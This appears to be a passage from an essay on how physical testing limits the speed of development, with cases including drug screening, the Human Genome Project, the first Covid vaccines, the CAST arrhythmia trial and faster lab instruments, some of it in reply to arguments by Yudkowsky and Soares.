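If a week's delay cost $100,000, testing all 100 at once would be cheapest. An AI system in a hurry would therefore often choose larger batches than a company would, if it had the money and equipment.

Cheaper tests favour larger batches. Loch and colleagues point out that when drug tests became much cheaper, companies went from testing perhaps five to ten compounds per round to testing hundreds or thousands. Faster tests favour more rounds, as when computer models of cars cut the wait for a result to almost nothing and engineers could learn from each result before trying the next design.

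The effect of unreliable tests is less clear. A 1999 draft of the paper concluded that they favour larger batches, because engineers learn less between rounds. Loch and colleagues conclude in the published version that unreliable tests make parallel testing less attractive. That is also plausible, because each additional test in a batch reveals less for the same price.

The model also assumes that a failed test eliminates only the design tested. If a failed test also gives evidence about similar designs, waiting for results becomes more valuable. *Sequential Testing of Product Designs* (Erat and Kavadias, 2008) analyses this kind of learning.

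Engineers can shorten testing even more by making a product's parts testable separately. Loch and colleagues repeat the economist Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who has to get all ten right at once faces 10²⁰ combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in total. Ten thieves with identical safes could each work on a different dial at the same time. In a real product, however, separable parts may make the whole heavier or less efficient, and parts that pass their own tests can still fail together, as chip makers have found.

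### Building for every likely answer

The flu vaccine is an example of a product designed to work for more than one possible answer. Two families of influenza B, Victoria and Yamagata, used to circulate every winter. Older American vaccines protected against only one of them, and experts had to choose which one about six months in advance. In about half of the ten winters from 2001, the other family turned out to be more common.

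Manufacturers then began to put both in the vaccine, so they no longer had to choose, but they had to grow and purify an additional ingredient every year. This worked because there were only two possibilities and the ingredients did not interfere much with each other, but a chemist could not put 1,000 possible drugs in one pill.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. It finished more than two years early and $300 million under budget. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as an example of people repeatedly finding and removing bottlenecks.

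Most of the genome was mapped somewhat earlier than the last two years of the project, the period they give. Laboratories produced most of the first draft in about 15 months, from spring 1999 to summer 2000, then spent much of the time until April 2003 filling gaps and correcting errors.

The basic chemistry of DNA sequencing dated from 1977. A laboratory copies a piece of DNA so that the copies end at different letters, then sorts the copies by length to read the sequence. At first people poured slabs of gel and loaded the samples by hand. Machines introduced in the late 1990s sorted DNA in thin tubes that they refilled automatically, so they could run almost unattended. New software estimated how reliable each letter was, which reduced human checking. A single run still took hours, and most of the speed came from running huge numbers of samples side by side.

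Some of the saving came from insight. Celera, a private company that entered the race in 1998, skipped the slow work of first putting large pieces of DNA in order. It broke the whole genome into random fragments and used computers to find where they overlapped. This replaced laboratory work with computing, although Celera also used data from the public project. Money was also essential. Celera bought hundreds of the new machines, and the public project's funders responded with larger grants.

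The work also suited this approach unusually well, because a laboratory could read one fragment without knowing the result for any other. Even so, about 8 per cent of the genome was still missing in 2003, mostly in long repetitive stretches where short fragments looked alike. Scientists finished the sequence only in 2022, using instruments that could read much longer pieces.

### The first Covid vaccines

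Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed their Covid vaccine in two days, but it took almost a year to reach the public. The table breaks down the 342 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the vaccine's emergency authorisation in the United States.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first batch | 13 January to 24 February | 42 |
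| Preparing to give the first dose | 24 February to 16 March | 21 |
| Early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, until its first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| Final data and review | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of the time. Thinking mattered much more in the years before the pandemic, although much of the work done then was experimental. Scientists studying MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, had found that changing two amino acids holds the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Others had worked out how to stop RNA from provoking a harmful reaction and how to deliver it into cells in tiny drops of fat.

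Moderna and the US government also saved time by spending money and accepting risk. Moderna began testing the vaccine in people before it had finished the usual animal experiments, and began the large trial while still following people in earlier ones. The government committed more than $10 billion to its vaccine programme and paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If they had failed, much of that money would have been wasted. The government also supported several vaccines at once to prepare for different trial results.

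The trials still had to wait for participants' bodies to respond to the vaccine. Moderna gave its two doses 28 days apart and started counting cases for its main result 14 days after the second, so no participant could contribute to that result until six weeks after the first dose. American regulators also wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after their last dose, in case harmful effects appeared.

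Researchers then had to wait for enough participants to fall ill. Moderna planned its main analysis for 151 cases, which would take about six weeks at 100 cases a month but 15 months at ten a month. The autumn wave of infections therefore made the trial much faster. When infections fell in Britain that summer, Oxford University was already extending its trials to Brazil and South Africa, where the virus was spreading. Researchers could have deliberately infected volunteers instead of waiting, but the disease was new and had no reliable cure. Britain began a small study of this kind only in March 2021.

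The failure of CureVac's RNA vaccine shows why the large trials were worth the wait. The German company's vaccine also targeted the spike protein, but it was only about 48 per cent effective in its large trial in 2021. It used unmodified RNA and a lower dose, and new variants of the virus were spreading by then. Some scientists had expected the unmodified RNA to do worse, but nobody could have calculated the vaccine's effectiveness from its design.

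### Waits that are hard to shorten

Watching 10,000 machines for a month reveals random faults as well as watching 1,000 for ten months, but it cannot reveal a fault that takes a year of wear to develop.

It is hard to shorten a test that has to wait for something to grow. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis divides only about once a day, so growing it from a patient's sample takes weeks. A genetic test can detect it in about two hours, but it misses some samples with few bacteria and may detect dead ones after treatment. It can therefore shorten diagnosis much more than a study of whether a drug has cured the patient. Wheat is easier to speed up. Breeders who give it 22 hours of light a day can grow up to six generations a year, but they still need real seasons to learn how a new variety does in the field.

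The pace of a disease also limits how short a trial can be. An antibiotic trial can finish in days or weeks because the infection soon clears up or gets worse. Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, and trials usually last about 18 months because untreated patients take that long to decline measurably. A larger trial can end sooner because it can detect a smaller difference, but a shorter trial cannot show whether the benefit lasts.

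Transport and manufacturing are easier to speed up with money, up to a point. A company can fly a sample instead of shipping it, or move the laboratory next to the factory. But a spacecraft usually takes six months or more to reach Mars, and the planets are well placed for the journey only once every 26 months. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build, and its most advanced machines can take more than a year to arrive. An AI that needed such equipment would save time by using existing machines, even if a better one was possible.

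### How surrogate tests mislead

A surrogate test measures something that changes quickly in place of the outcome that matters. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. They gave these patients drugs to suppress the extra beats. A portable recorder could show within days whether a drug did this, whereas comparing death rates would take months or years.

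The drugs encainide and flecainide did well on this surrogate. Researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first checked that the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, then compared them with a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

The extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, so suppressing them did not necessarily remove the danger. The drugs also slow the electrical signals in the heart, which can trigger a much more dangerous rhythm. Doctors could therefore use the surrogate to predict which patients were likely to die, but not which drugs would save them.

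Doctors already knew that such drugs sometimes caused dangerous heart rhythms, so they had reason to distrust the surrogate. But the existing evidence did not show whether the harm outweighed the benefit, and finding out required counting deaths.

Surrogates can save a lot of time once long trials have shown that they work. In the 1990s researchers found that patients whose HIV drugs greatly reduced the virus in their blood were much less likely to become ill or die. Regulators could then approve new drugs based on months of virus measurements. After the first Covid vaccine trials, regulators likewise accepted antibody levels as the main evidence for updated versions, so companies did not have to wait for thousands of people to be exposed to each new variant.

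### Building faster instruments

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that orders a single bacterium that can make all the drugs to be tested, or one that responds to radio instructions. Either might replace many slow requests to a laboratory, but somebody would have to develop the bacterium first. The chemical engineer Jay Keasling estimated that engineering microbes to make an ingredient of one malaria drug took about 150 person-years. Some of that was thinking time, but his team also had to find the right genes and adjust them in living cells. An AI with better models of cells would probably need fewer rounds of this lab work, though it is unclear how many fewer.

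Building a faster instrument saves time only if enough rounds are left. If it takes 20 weeks to build and shortens each round from four weeks to one, the time saved exceeds the build time in the seventh round. A project that needs ten rounds would take 30 weeks with the instrument, including the time to build it, and 40 without. If better reasoning had already cut the project to five rounds, it would take 25 weeks with the instrument and 20 without.

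An instrument that serves many projects can be worth building even if it delays the first project. After the Human Genome Project, several companies spent years developing and testing new sequencing chemistry and machines. These helped reduce the cost of reading a human genome from about $100 million in 2001 to roughly $1,000 by the late 2010s.
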